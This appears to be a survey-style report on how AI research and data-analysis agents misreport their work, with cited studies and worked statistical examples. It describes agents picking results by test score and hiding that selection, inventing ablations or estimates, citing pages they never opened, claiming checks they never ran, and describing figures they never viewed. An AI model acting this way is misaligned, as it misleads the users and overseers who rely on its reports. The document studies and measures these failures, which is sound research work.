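With the figures from the fine-tuning session, five identical models with a true score of 0.473, each tested on 50 fresh prompts, would have a best score of about 0.55. This large apparent improvement would be due entirely to luck. With 541 fresh prompts each, the best score would be about 0.50. Readers can allow for this effect only if they know about the other four runs.

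Luo and colleagues tested whether research agents select results in this way. Machine-learning researchers normally compare candidate methods on training and validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. Both systems they tested have a step that scores several candidate experiments and picks one to develop further or report. For each of 20 projects, the team took five candidates that ranked in the same order on every measure. They reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, and ran the selection step again. Each column below covers 200 trials.

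| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

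The systems used the test scores, since reversing the scores changed which candidates they picked. The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking the worst candidate to picking it almost half the time. The effect on Agent Laboratory was smaller but still clear.

This experiment shows how the systems choose, but not how many of their finished papers left out weaker runs. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* went further, reporting that the agents ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. The article drew on a report in Science about a conference talk by Shah. That may well have happened in some runs, but the table can't establish that it did. NDTV also quotes Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, as calling the core findings "worth taking seriously".

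InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen at the research organisation Epoch AI, provides more direct evidence. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise it, agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Once Owen removed the selection that fell outside the rules, little of the claimed improvement was left.

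An agent can reasonably deliver the best model from several attempts, but it needs new data to report how good that model is. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, a few attempts are enough to find a good piece of work, as long as someone checks that it follows the rules before it is used, but ranking one set-up against another takes tens of runs. The study also checked results on a later year and found smaller gains than in the year used for tuning.

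Agents can select among methods of analysis as well as among runs, as in the minimum-wage example from Gunsilius and colleagues. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents the same data and question but different personas. The personas led the agents to different and often opposite conclusions, in line with each persona's beliefs. On immigration data that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between estimates by human researchers with different ideologies. Independent AI reviewers passed 86% of the agents' reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. Most of the individual analyses were defensible, so a reader of one report would have had little reason to suspect that another choice of method would have reversed the answer.

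Agents can also be selective about reviews of their work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes two agents that wrote research papers and used several automated tools to review their drafts. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports. Human experts rejected both papers.

### What a short report leaves out

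Any readable report has to leave out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define omission as the share of actions in the log that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that match a claim) / (all actions in the log)

One study found that reports by programming agents mentioned about one action in eleven. When the researchers gave the reports to a language model and asked it to list the agent's actions, it recovered about a fifth of the log, counting only the types of action. Neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the agent's work, so a high omission rate is not in itself a sign of a bad session.

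Much of the omission occurs because the reports are much shorter than the logs. Sessions with any logged actions averaged about 65 actions, while the reports made about four claims each, and the study matched each claim to at most one action. A report would have to nearly copy the log to score well on this measure. The measure also counts every action equally, whether the agent listed a folder's contents or discarded half the data.

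Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked a more useful question, which was how many facts about the work a reader can recover from the reports. Their study, CTXGAP, used 37 real programming problems and worked as follows:

1. An agent worked through each problem in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing, and assessing the remaining risks.
2. After each stage, a language model extracted facts from the record so far, such as a failed attempt, a decision or an open risk, and turned them into questions with reference answers.
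3. A model answered each question from the agent's reports so far, and the same model answered it again from the full record.
4. A separate model graded the answers.

| What the answering model had | Score on 4,799 questions |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The agents themselves scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them the questions directly, so they had the information but left it out of their reports. The gap remained for 30 problems where hidden tests confirmed the fix, with final scores of 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record.

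The 92.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the questions came from the record. The researchers also dropped questions that the full record couldn't at least partly answer, although this changed the gap by only about half a point. A more serious objection is that many of the questions may have been about details nobody needs. To check, Xu and colleagues had two models label a sample of the questions by whether the answer would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both models labeled relevant, the scores were 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the record. No human supervisors chose those questions, but trivial details don't seem to explain the gap.

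Often the report mentioned the subject, but too vaguely to be useful. One agent had written two test scripts with different purposes, and its report mentioned only a test with a fake version of the database program psql. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to vague mentions like this, and 42% and 34% to facts the reports left out completely. In a follow-up experiment, adding another brief mention of the missing fact made no measurable difference. Adding the supporting evidence raised the score by 18.9 points more than the mention alone, though the researchers could see the reference answers when they chose that evidence.

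When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports without making them longer, scores rose by about eight points. Most of the gap remained, so length and choice of content both seem to matter.

An omission misleads readers when the missing fact would change how they understand something the report includes. In the CTXGAP study, one agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, found that with certain custom user accounts, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports didn't explain this. Someone deciding whether to release the change would need to know about the error, but not which files the agent had opened.

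In a data report, the facts most worth including are usually the ones that limit what a number shows. If a mean covers nine seeds because the tenth crashed, the report should mention the crash. An accuracy measured on a subset should appear with the subset's size, and the highest score from twenty attempts should have a short label such as "best of 20 runs".

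## Where do reported numbers come from when no code produced them?

When no code produced a number in a report, the model may have calculated it while writing, reproduced it from its training data, guessed it, or reported it as the result of an experiment that never took place. A reader usually can't tell such a number from one the code produced, because the sentence looks the same either way.

### Arithmetic done while writing

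The "9.5% fall" in the two-group example was harmless because both inputs were in the output and the division was right. But no interpreter checks a calculation the model does in its text.

The arithmetic can also be right and the claim still wrong, as in the case of the 596 picojoules from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. The agent, running on GPT-5 mini, was comparing how much energy small neural networks use. One of the networks was pruned, which means that half of its weights were zero. The agent's code gave this network an energy of 1191.4 picojoules, exactly the same as the unpruned version. The report gave about 596, which is half:

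1191.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 595.7

The halving comes from an assumption, stated in brackets, of "sparse execution", in which the hardware skips multiplications by zero. Pruning might well save energy on such hardware, but the agent never ran a calculation that included this assumption. Its only computed result showed no saving, yet the agent concluded in its report that pruning reduces energy. It also claimed "3–60× lower energy" from a ratio of operation counts, without measuring energy.

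A faithful version would have reported the two figures separately: "Our calculation showed no saving from pruning (1191.4 pJ with and without it). If the hardware skipped every zero weight, the energy might fall to about 596 pJ."

A model can also choose the wrong formula. Suppose the output lists a mean wait of 30 minutes for 400 patients and 60 minutes for another 20. A model that averages the two means gets 45 minutes, but the mean wait for all the patients is (400 × 30 + 20 × 60) / 420 = 31.4 minutes. Some quantities can't be calculated from the printed values at all, such as the median of two merged groups when the output gives only their separate medians. A report that gives the merged median without code to compute it contains a guess.

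Strong models seem to do single calculations in text fairly well. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. The models solved them once by writing a Python function that an interpreter ran, and once by reasoning in text. For models that can program, the two scores differed by at most about three percentage points.

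Text answers did worse on problems that need repeated calculation. In one, the formula for a particle's diameter contains a correction that depends on the diameter, so the solver has to guess a diameter, compute the correction, get a new diameter and repeat until the value stops changing. Text answers often stopped after one round or only mentioned that the problem needed repetition. Stopping early can cause a large error. For x = cos x, starting from 1, the first round gives 0.54, but the values eventually settle at 0.74. A reader who sees only "0.54" in a report can't tell how many rounds the model did.

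### Numbers from memory

Language models can reproduce many figures from their training data. Suppose an agent analyses a copy of Iris, a table of measurements of 150 flowers that appears in many tutorials. The average sepal length in the standard file is 5.84 cm, a value that probably appeared many times in the model's training data. If the model writes 5.84 without computing anything, the figure is right for an unchanged copy but may be wrong if the user has removed rows.

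Comparisons with earlier research carry a similar risk. An agent might measure the accuracy of its own method and compare it with an accuracy it remembers for a published method. Even if it remembers the figure correctly, the published figure may come from different test data.

It is hard to prove that a number came from memory. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a MiniMax-M3 agent that studied how much rating firms disagree about companies' environmental and social records. Its report listed six ratings for Volkswagen, such as 23.6 from Sustainalytics and 72 from EcoVadis, and cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the primary source. According to the log, the agent never opened that page, and all 25 of its attempts to open two similar addresses failed.

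The ratings could have come from the model's memory or from search result snippets, and it isn't clear from the log which. Either way, the citation was false. The false citation also mattered to the result, because the ratings for Volkswagen differed more than those for any other company in the data, and the report's main conclusion compared disagreement across markets.

Systems differ a lot in how often they include made-up citations or data of unknown origin. In the study, eight combinations of model and software each attempted 100 research tasks, and an LLM judge with access to the files checked for this fault. It found the fault in 13 runs with GLM-5.2 and 61 with GPT-5 mini. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall, but the study doesn't report its accuracy on this fault.

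### Estimates that read like measurements

When an agent can't get a value it needs, it may supply a plausible one. That is often reasonable if the report labels the estimate. In another run from the same study, an agent running GLM-5.2 could find no published figure for the energy needed to press argan oil. It used values for rapeseed and coconut, 0.03 to 0.05 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and disclosed the substitution under limitations, so readers can tell that the figure is an estimate and may be poor.

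In a second run, MiniMax-M3 was less open. The agent was writing a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier trials, and needed the average weight gain in each group. For one trial, the web-fetching tool returned a message that the figures were in unreadable images and that it could not estimate them. The agent then put its own estimates into the code. In a comment in the script, it described "reconstructing" the averages from an assumed gain of about 2,800 grams in the control group.

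From these inputs the script calculated Hedges' g, a standard measure of the size of an effect:

g = J × (treated mean − control mean) / s

Here s is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, and J is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. If s is 300 grams, an error of 300 grams in one of the means changes g by about 1. The report gave g = −2.55 (p = 0.047) at a dose of 15% and called the effect significantly negative, but a p-value accounts only for chance variation in the data, not for the possibility that someone guessed them.

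Comparing the report with the script's output would not reveal a problem in this case, because the code did produce −2.55 under the right name. But the model had typed invented values into the script. The study treats the case as borderline because some of the inputs were genuine and the agent had called the step a reconstruction in its code.

An agent can also guess a finding without giving any number. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) describes an agent that had to decide whether two series of measurements were correlated. It planned to compute the correlation, but its code kept failing with syntax errors. Eventually it wrote that it would "assume that the correlation is positive" and chose that answer. The assumption was visible in its reasoning but not in its final answer, which was just one of three options.

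Such guesses were a minority. A judge found that 93.6% of the agents' answers were based mainly on code when they could reach the data only through code. The remaining answers were 42.0% accurate, compared with 63.7% for all answers. The judge attributed about half of the remaining answers to supposed hints in the wording of the question.

### Experiments invented for a reviewer

An agent may be more likely to invent results when someone asks for results it doesn't have. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, found this while building a research agent that tries to improve on a published machine-learning method. Their system works in stages:

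1. A coding agent receives a published paper and its code, and tries out changes until the results beat the original.
2. It runs ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes.
3. A writing agent drafts a paper from summaries of the results. The system converts the ablation results into tables automatically, which the researchers credit with greatly reducing copying errors.
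4. Automated reviewers comment on the draft, and the writing agent revises it. The system goes through its revision steps three times.

When a reviewer asked for more ablations, the writing agent invented them. The researchers told it not to make up results, but this worked only when it also had enough real ablations to report. The experiments had ended before the revision step, which could edit the paper but not run anything new, so the agent could satisfy the reviewer only by adding text. That probably explains why the instruction had so little effect on its own, although the researchers didn't test this separately.

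The team used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 as the writing agent and GPT-4o for the reviewers. Both models are now well behind the current ones. The team found invented content by comparing the papers with the code and results. Because they found it while developing the system rather than in a controlled trial, it shows that a writing agent can invent content but not how often that happens.

Automated review can favour invented material. A reviewer that has only the text can't tell whether a reported experiment was run. The team generated 18 papers, six for each of three published methods, and scored them with DeepReviewer, a separate model trained to review papers. For one method, they selected a paper that had scored 6, although others had scored 6.25 and 6.50. They found more made-up numbers and claims in the higher-scoring papers.

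### Runs and checks that never happened

The invented ablations came with results, but in other cases the false part is mainly the claim that the agent carried out a procedure. One agent in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared two historical texts on heredity and environment. Its report described a "robustness check" in which the agent had catalogued 30 remarks about environment in one text and 14 claims about heredity in the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 10 features for one side and 11 for the other, which the agent itself had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1.

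The report also claimed that the agent had coded both texts in full, although the downloaded versions broke off partway through. An automated grader gave the work full marks on every criterion because it never compared the report with the code.

Sometimes the agent runs real code but describes a more impressive method. An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that it had used second-order self-force equations, a demanding way to calculate how a small body spirals into a black hole. Its code used a simpler approximation with coefficients that the model had hard-coded. The reported difference of 2.5 to 2.9 radians did come from a run, but of the simpler approximation.

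Models can make similar claims when they answer without tools. Ran and colleagues re-examined the solutions recorded for AtmosSci-Bench, an earlier set of test questions. Some solutions described running code, although apparently none had run. The test scored only the final choice, so it had marked these solutions as ordinary wrong answers. In a second set of questions, GPT-4o had to work out how quickly the error of a numerical method shrinks as its grid gets finer. It claimed to have done a Taylor expansion, the standard derivation, and collected the error terms, but it had relied on a rule of thumb.

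These cases led Ran and colleagues to require executable code in their own test. They grade the number that the interpreter produces, so a model gains nothing by pretending to have run something. They still found some fabricated executions, but these were rare and occurred only with smaller models. The record of a run rarely shows whether such claims are deliberate.

### Evidence that most claimed runs are real

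The studies that looked more systematically for agents making up results found much less of it than a reader might expect from these cases.

Rechtorík and colleagues had a category for values that appear in neither the data nor the code's output. Their judge put the rate at 0% in all three set-ups, whether the agent received the raw data, a tool for running code, or both. But the rates are in whole percentages, and each set-up had roughly 3,500 answers, so up to about 17 cases per set-up could round down to zero. The questions were also multiple choice, which gives a model little reason to state a number. The researchers validated the judge on only 36 examples, too few to show whether it would detect such rare cases.

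Software testing offers a more direct comparison, because an agent's claim that the tests pass can be set against its log of commands. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, did this for 14 combinations of model and software, with 18 runs each. The count covers three faults together:

- claiming that the tests pass without having run any
- running a destructive command and never mentioning it
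- editing files and then saying almost nothing about it

Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, had at least one of these faults in 5 of its 18 runs, and Claude Code did in 2. Most of the other combinations had none. The study doesn't separate the three faults, so at most 5 Gemini CLI runs and 2 Claude Code runs included claims about tests the agent hadn't run.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, audited more steps. Four agents each made a series of changes to small web applications and reported after every step. Dhuri confirmed by hand which reports claimed that the tests passed, and used a program to look for test runs in the logs.

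| Agent | Steps | Reports claiming that tests pass | Steps in which the agent ran tests before reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 180 | 161 | 180 |
| Codex CLI | 108 | 106 | 108 |
| Gemini CLI | 108 | 80 | Unknown: the log counts actions but omits the commands |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 108 | 93 | Unknown: the program did not read these commands |

In all 288 steps with readable commands, the agent had run the tests before it reported. These steps included 267 claims that tests passed, and none relied on an invented test run. If the claims were independent, the true rate of invented runs would very likely be below about 1.1%, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in 267 claims. The claims weren't fully independent, because each agent worked through its tasks in chains of three steps, so the real upper limit is somewhat higher.

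In 11 steps, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and that all tests passed, but the work failed more than half of the hidden tests that Dhuri had written. The agent's own tests had passed, so its statement about them was accurate. But it had added a requirement that the task didn't ask for, based on a strict reading of a rule in the project's files, and the work didn't meet the task as Dhuri understood it.

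Both agents had the tools to run a test suite, which takes one short command. The writing agent that invented ablations couldn't get real ones just by revising the paper. This difference may matter more than which model was used, but no study here compared the same model with and without the ability to run what it was asked to report.

### Why a missing number may still be genuine

A real result could easily look invented if its log is unreadable, like those in the table. Gemini CLI may well have run its tests before each of its 80 claims, but its log doesn't contain the commands. Someone who treated missing evidence as proof of fabrication would have judged all 80 claims to be fabricated.

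A reported number can lack a matching output for equally ordinary reasons. The agent may not have saved the value, or a later script may have overwritten the file that held it. The model may also have derived the number correctly, like the 9.5%, or taken it from a web page it actually read.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from a missing number can be. Let i be the share of reported numbers that the model invented, u the chance that a genuine number is missing from the files, and m the chance that an invented number matches nothing in them. Among all the numbers without a match, the invented share is

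i m / (i m + (1 − i) u).

Suppose that 2% of the numbers are invented and 5% of the genuine ones are unmatched. If no invented number matched anything by accident (m = 1), only about 29% of the unmatched numbers would be inventions. But many invented numbers would match something by accident. In the test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, 88% of deliberately wrong values did, which suggests that m could be as low as 12%. Inventions would then make up about 5% of the unmatched numbers. The initial 2% and 5% are assumptions, but unmatched numbers do seem uncommon. The same researchers found just six numbers without a source in their human-labelled sample.

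Stronger evidence comes from what the record does contain, such as the 1191.4 picojoules in the agent's own file or the comment about reconstructed averages in the meta-analysis script. A complete command log can also show that the agent never ran anything that could have produced the number.

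## Why do descriptions of plots differ from the plotted data?

A printed table reaches the model as text, so the model can copy the digits. A plot is an image, and the agent may save it without opening it. The model then bases its description on the code, printed numbers or the expected result. In other cases, the harness returns the image and the model misreads it. Errors from these two causes can look identical in the report, but showing agents their figures would only help with plots they hadn't opened.

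### Figures the agent never opened

Suppose an agent has six months of order data and runs this code:

```
monthly = orders.groupby("month")["count"].sum()
monthly.plot()
plt.savefig("trend.png")
print("saved trend.png")
```

Suppose a model's code plots six order totals, 102, 98, 105, 97, 103 and 99, but the only output the model receives is "saved trend.png". If the model then writes "Figure 1 shows that orders are steadily declining", the decline must have come from something other than the output, perhaps from a user who asked why orders were falling.

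According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), most research agents make charts by writing a plotting script that other software runs. This process doesn't require the model to look at the finished chart, but some systems add a step that checks it. The system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) sends the figure, its caption and the passages that mention it to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. That model judges whether the caption describes the figure accurately. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that automatic caption checks tend to judge how helpful a caption is, not whether its numbers match the figure.

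A model can describe a figure accurately without opening it if the code printed the plotted values. But those values don't show how the figure looks. Fixed axis limits can cut off the highest points, and one line can hide another.

No published study seems to count how often data agents describe figures they never opened. The closest evidence is in *Mirage*, where Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without including the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases on average. With the extra instructions that evaluations often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The questions implied that an image existed, and an agent that has just saved a figure also has reason to think one exists. Unlike the tested models, though, the agent can usually open the image.

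### What the execution record can show

The record usually shows whether the model received the figure:

1. Find the last command that wrote the image file before the report.
2. Look for an image in the output of that command or a later one. Some notebooks return every displayed figure automatically, so there may be no separate command that opens the file.
3. Check that the model received the same version that appears in the report. An agent that opened `trend.png`, corrected the data and saved the file again may be describing the old figure.
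4. If no image reached the model, look for printed values that could support the description.

If the model never received the image, it can't have misread it. But some logs store only text, so an image missing from the log is evidence that the model never received it only if the log would have kept images.

An image in the record doesn't prove that the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the answer alone can't show whether it did, and compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. Someone could run this comparison on an agent's last step. If the description stays the same without the figure, it probably didn't depend on the figure, although printed numbers could have led to the same correct description.

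### How a model takes in a chart

A vision-language model typically has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. An adapter converts these lists into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

In *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B received charts of 1344 × 1344 pixels and turned each into a grid of 48 × 48 image tokens, so each token covered a 28 × 28 pixel square. If a chart's vertical axis ran from 0 to 1 over 1,000 pixels, the test scores of 0.887 and 0.894 in the earlier table would be 7 pixels apart, a quarter of the height of one square. A token can hold some information about positions inside its square, so the model might still tell the two scores apart, but the difference is very small.

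To read one bar, the model has to find the series in the legend, find the right bar above its label, locate the top and convert the height into a number using the axis. Niu and colleagues tested which parts of the image mattered by making pairs of charts that differed in one respect, such as the height of a bar. They ran a model on the changed chart, replaced part of its internal state with the state from the original chart, and measured how far its preference moved back towards the original answer:

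R = (Mₚ − M꜀) / (Mₒ − M꜀)

M measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the changed one. The subscripts stand for the original chart (o), the changed chart (c) and the changed chart with the replacement (p). R is 1 if the replacement fully restores the preference and 0 if it has no effect. Replacing the states around the top of the bar, where the height had changed, gave an average R of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the model and the setting. Replacing those around the part of the bar that stayed the same gave 0.33 to 0.49. When the models read a bar correctly, they seem to rely mainly on its top, as a person would.

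Information can also get lost between the vision encoder and the language model. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) gave three open models simple scatter plots with up to 16 points. A linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, could recover every point's position from the encoder. Yet none of the models ever counted the points correctly when there were 16, and two of them listed only about 20% of the coordinates correctly on crowded plots.

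Supplying the correct coordinates as text helped those two models with distances and averages. But it made all three worse at judging correlations and clusters in larger plots, so printing every value does not replace computing the correlation in code. Current agents use much larger models, which may not have the same weakness.

### Which readings fail

Values without printed labels are a common source of error. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), models recovering the data table behind a chart struggled more with exact values than with the chart's structure. Gemini scored 95.2 out of 100 on grouped bar charts and 79.2 on area charts, where filled regions overlap or stack. Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 48.4 to 13.9. Crossing lines probably cause similar trouble, since the model has to track which line is which after they meet.

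Models also smooth over irregular data. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) found that models often missed sharp spikes and drops in line charts, and instead repeated the previous value or followed a gentler trend. Bars of zero height led to errors in the values that followed. This is a serious weakness in data analysis because a spike or a zero is often the most important result to report.

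A model can locate a point correctly and still misread its value because of the axis. Niu and colleagues tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, which read about 97% of the original bars correctly. When the researchers changed a bar's height, the legend or the category labels, the models read both the original and the changed version correctly in about 95% of pairs. When the researchers changed the scale of the vertical axis, that share fell to 72% for Qwen2.5-VL and 85% for InternVL3.5.

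Those axes all started at zero and had evenly spaced marks, so the study didn't cover logarithmic or truncated axes, which are harder to read. On a logarithmic axis, the point halfway between 10 and 100 is about 32, but a model that assumes even spacing would read 55. A truncated axis makes small changes look large. The monthly orders range from 97 to 105, which fills 80% of the height on an axis from 96 to 106 but less than 7% on an axis from 0 to 120. Plotting libraries often fit the axis to the data, so an agent's own charts may exaggerate changes.

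A model can misread colours by matching a line to the wrong legend entry, so that it describes the curve correctly but gives it the wrong name, or by misjudging a shade on a colour scale. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) found the second error especially in maps that use colour gradients. Text can also be hard to read. In *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (2026), most models made more mistakes copying vertical axis labels than horizontal ones, probably because the vertical labels are rotated.

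### How accurate are chart descriptions?

Older studies found frequent errors. *ChartInsighter* (2025) counted 199 false statements in 80 line-chart summaries totaling 1,083 sentences. About 22% of the false statements gave the wrong direction for a trend, and 1.5% called a fluctuating series stable or a stable series fluctuating. *ChartCap* (2025) reported a rate of 20% for wrong maximums or minimums in 100 captions from the models it tested, though this could be a share of either the errors or the captions.

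 Another 13% described an axis that didn't exist, and 7% left out a data series.

Newer models read charts more accurately. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) attributes the improvement to the model rather than to prompting, and *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) treats basic chart-reading ability as established. Models still make errors on harder tests. *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) had seven models describe 896 complex charts from scientific papers, and *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 bar, line and pie charts.

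| Study | Task | Best model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Share of statements in a description that match the chart | 95.0% (GPT-5.4) | 73.5% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Oamen and colleagues | Quality of a description, out of 100 | 91.6 (GPT-5.2) | 62.2 (Phi-4 Multimodal) |
| Oamen and colleagues | Questions about counts, calculations, comparisons and patterns | 81.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.6% (Phi-4 Multimodal) |

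Even if each statement in a description is 95% likely to be correct, about 64% of descriptions with 20 statements would contain at least one false statement, assuming errors are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Wang and colleagues found that models often confused colours and misread unlabelled values, which led to wrong trends, comparisons and extremes. In the other study, the most common error was attaching the wrong label to something in the chart. LLM judges did the scoring in both studies, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

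Models also differ in what they do when they can't read part of a chart. Oamen and colleagues blurred parts of charts that couldn't be inferred from the rest, then asked models about them directly. GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty in 8% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 71%. In one chart, GPT-5.2 gave a blurred label as "Customer Support", although the label was "Academic Funding" and the chart had no customer support category. An agent whose chart has tiny or overlapping labels could easily make a similar mistake.

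Surrounding text can lead a model to describe an image inaccurately. In a test that put false claims into captions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image for 89% of the claims, but Phi-4 Multimodal for only 5%. An analysis agent has usually written the figure's title and formed a hypothesis before it opens the figure, so its context may already suggest an answer.

Context from the manuscript can also help a model describe figures accurately. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a model explained 66 scientific figures directly, and 45 of the explanations contained an unsupported or contradicted claim. An agent built on the same model and given context from the manuscript made such a claim in 5. A claim counted as supported if either the image or the manuscript backed it, which probably favoured the agent.

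A model may also read a figure correctly without comparing it with the text. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, asked six models to review 31 papers, each with a known contradiction between a figure or table and the text. Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but graders judged that only 3.3% identified the contradiction. In a separate run, naming the figure in the prompt without mentioning an error raised this rate from 4.3% to 20.4%. The grading was lenient, so the true rates may be lower. So an agent may open its own figure and still not notice that its text contradicts the figure.

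### Comparing a statistic with its plot

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, built a system that makes a model examine plots before it writes the report. They focused on a related problem, in which a correct statistic gives a false impression of the data. For example, a correlation may depend almost entirely on one unusual point. Their system, EDAgent, produces statistics and charts in separate streams and then compares them:

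1. A model writes code for descriptive statistics, and the software runs it. GPT-5.1 turns the output into findings, with instructions not to add any numbers.
2. GPT-5.1 names something that could make a finding misleading, such as an outlier or a very small group, and requests a chart that would reveal it.
3. Two other models plan the charts, and GPT-5.1 writes the plotting code, which the software runs.
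4. GPT-5.1 receives the finished charts with the findings. It decides whether to retain, qualify or reconsider each interpretation, and has to name the visible feature behind its decision.
5. GPT-5.1 writes the report from the findings and these decisions.

In one case, the code found a correlation of −0.34 between horsepower and sales for passenger cars. The scatter plot showed the Dodge Viper far from the other cars, with about 450 horsepower and low sales. The others formed a loose cloud without a clear line. EDAgent kept the number but added that the correlation might depend on the Viper. It could have settled the question by recomputing the correlation without that car, but it didn't.

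In another case, the average house price rose from 4.95 million for three bedrooms to 5.73 million for four. Box plots showed that the medians differed less and that a few expensive houses accounted for part of the gap, so the system qualified this finding too. For the Iris flower measurements, the charts agreed with the statistics, and the system retained the interpretation. The system didn't reconsider a finding in any of the published cases, and the study doesn't report how often it reached each decision.

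The researchers ran EDAgent on 87 public datasets. GPT-5.1 scored each report once, from 1 to 5, on six criteria.

| Criterion | Reports with full marks |
|---|---|
| Clear analytical narrative | 96.6% |
| Use of charts to examine the statistics | 93.1% |
| Correct facts, and text that agrees with the charts | 87.4% |
| Specific next steps | 75.9% |
| Information added by the charts | 70.1% |
| Warnings about problems in the data | 52.9% |

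The 87.4% is the most relevant figure here, but it combines wrong numbers with wrong descriptions of charts, so it can't give an error rate for either. GPT-5.1 was judging reports it had helped write, and it had only a sample of the data to check them against. The study included no human ratings and no comparison with a system that skipped the visual check. It therefore shows that the procedure can run on varied data, but not that the procedure makes reports more accurate.

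The procedure ensures that a model receives the charts, but the model can still misread them. The procedure also runs in one direction, so a surprising chart can't lead to a new calculation. The paper's own text contains the kind of mismatch it warns about, giving the number of five-bedroom houses without air conditioning in one chart as four and, a few lines later, as two.

### Testing a trend word

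A few lines of code can check whether the data show orders "steadily declining." The changes from month to month were −4, +7, −8, +6 and −4. Orders rose in two of the five steps, and both rises were larger than two of the three falls, so the decline wasn't steady.

A weaker claim is that orders were declining overall. The usual test fits a straight line through the points. With the months numbered x = 1 to 6 and the order totals as y, the slope is

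b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = −4 / 17.5 ≈ −0.23 orders a month.

The slope is negative, but it is tiny compared with the monthly swings of 4 to 8. Its standard error is about 0.83, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 2.1. With six points the interval is rough, but the data clearly don't establish a decline. They don't establish that orders were flat either, since a fall of 2 a month is within the interval.

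The slope alone can't support the word "steadily". A series that fell by exactly 0.23 every month would have the same slope, and "steadily declining" would describe it correctly. Each trend word needs its own calculation:

| Wording | What to compute | Result | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Steadily declining" | The sign of each monthly change | Three falls, two rises | No |
| "Declining overall" | The slope and its uncertainty | −0.23, interval −2.5 to 2.1 | Not established |
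| "Lower at the end than at the start" | Last value minus first | 99 − 102 = −3 | Yes |
| "Fluctuating" | The size and sign of the changes | Changes of 4 to 8, reversing every month | Yes |
| "Stable" | The range, against a limit set in advance | 97 to 105 | Yes if the limit is 100 ± 5, no if it is 100 ± 2 |
| "Peaked in month three" | The largest value and its month | 105, in month three | Yes |
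| "Falling faster and faster" | Whether each fall is larger than the last | Falls of 4, 8 and 4, with rises between | No |

The comparison of the first and last months is true but depends heavily on where the series starts. Orders rose by 1 from the second month to the sixth. A faithful description would be "Orders fluctuated between 97 and 105 a month, with no clear trend."

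## How often do written conclusions diverge from computed outputs?

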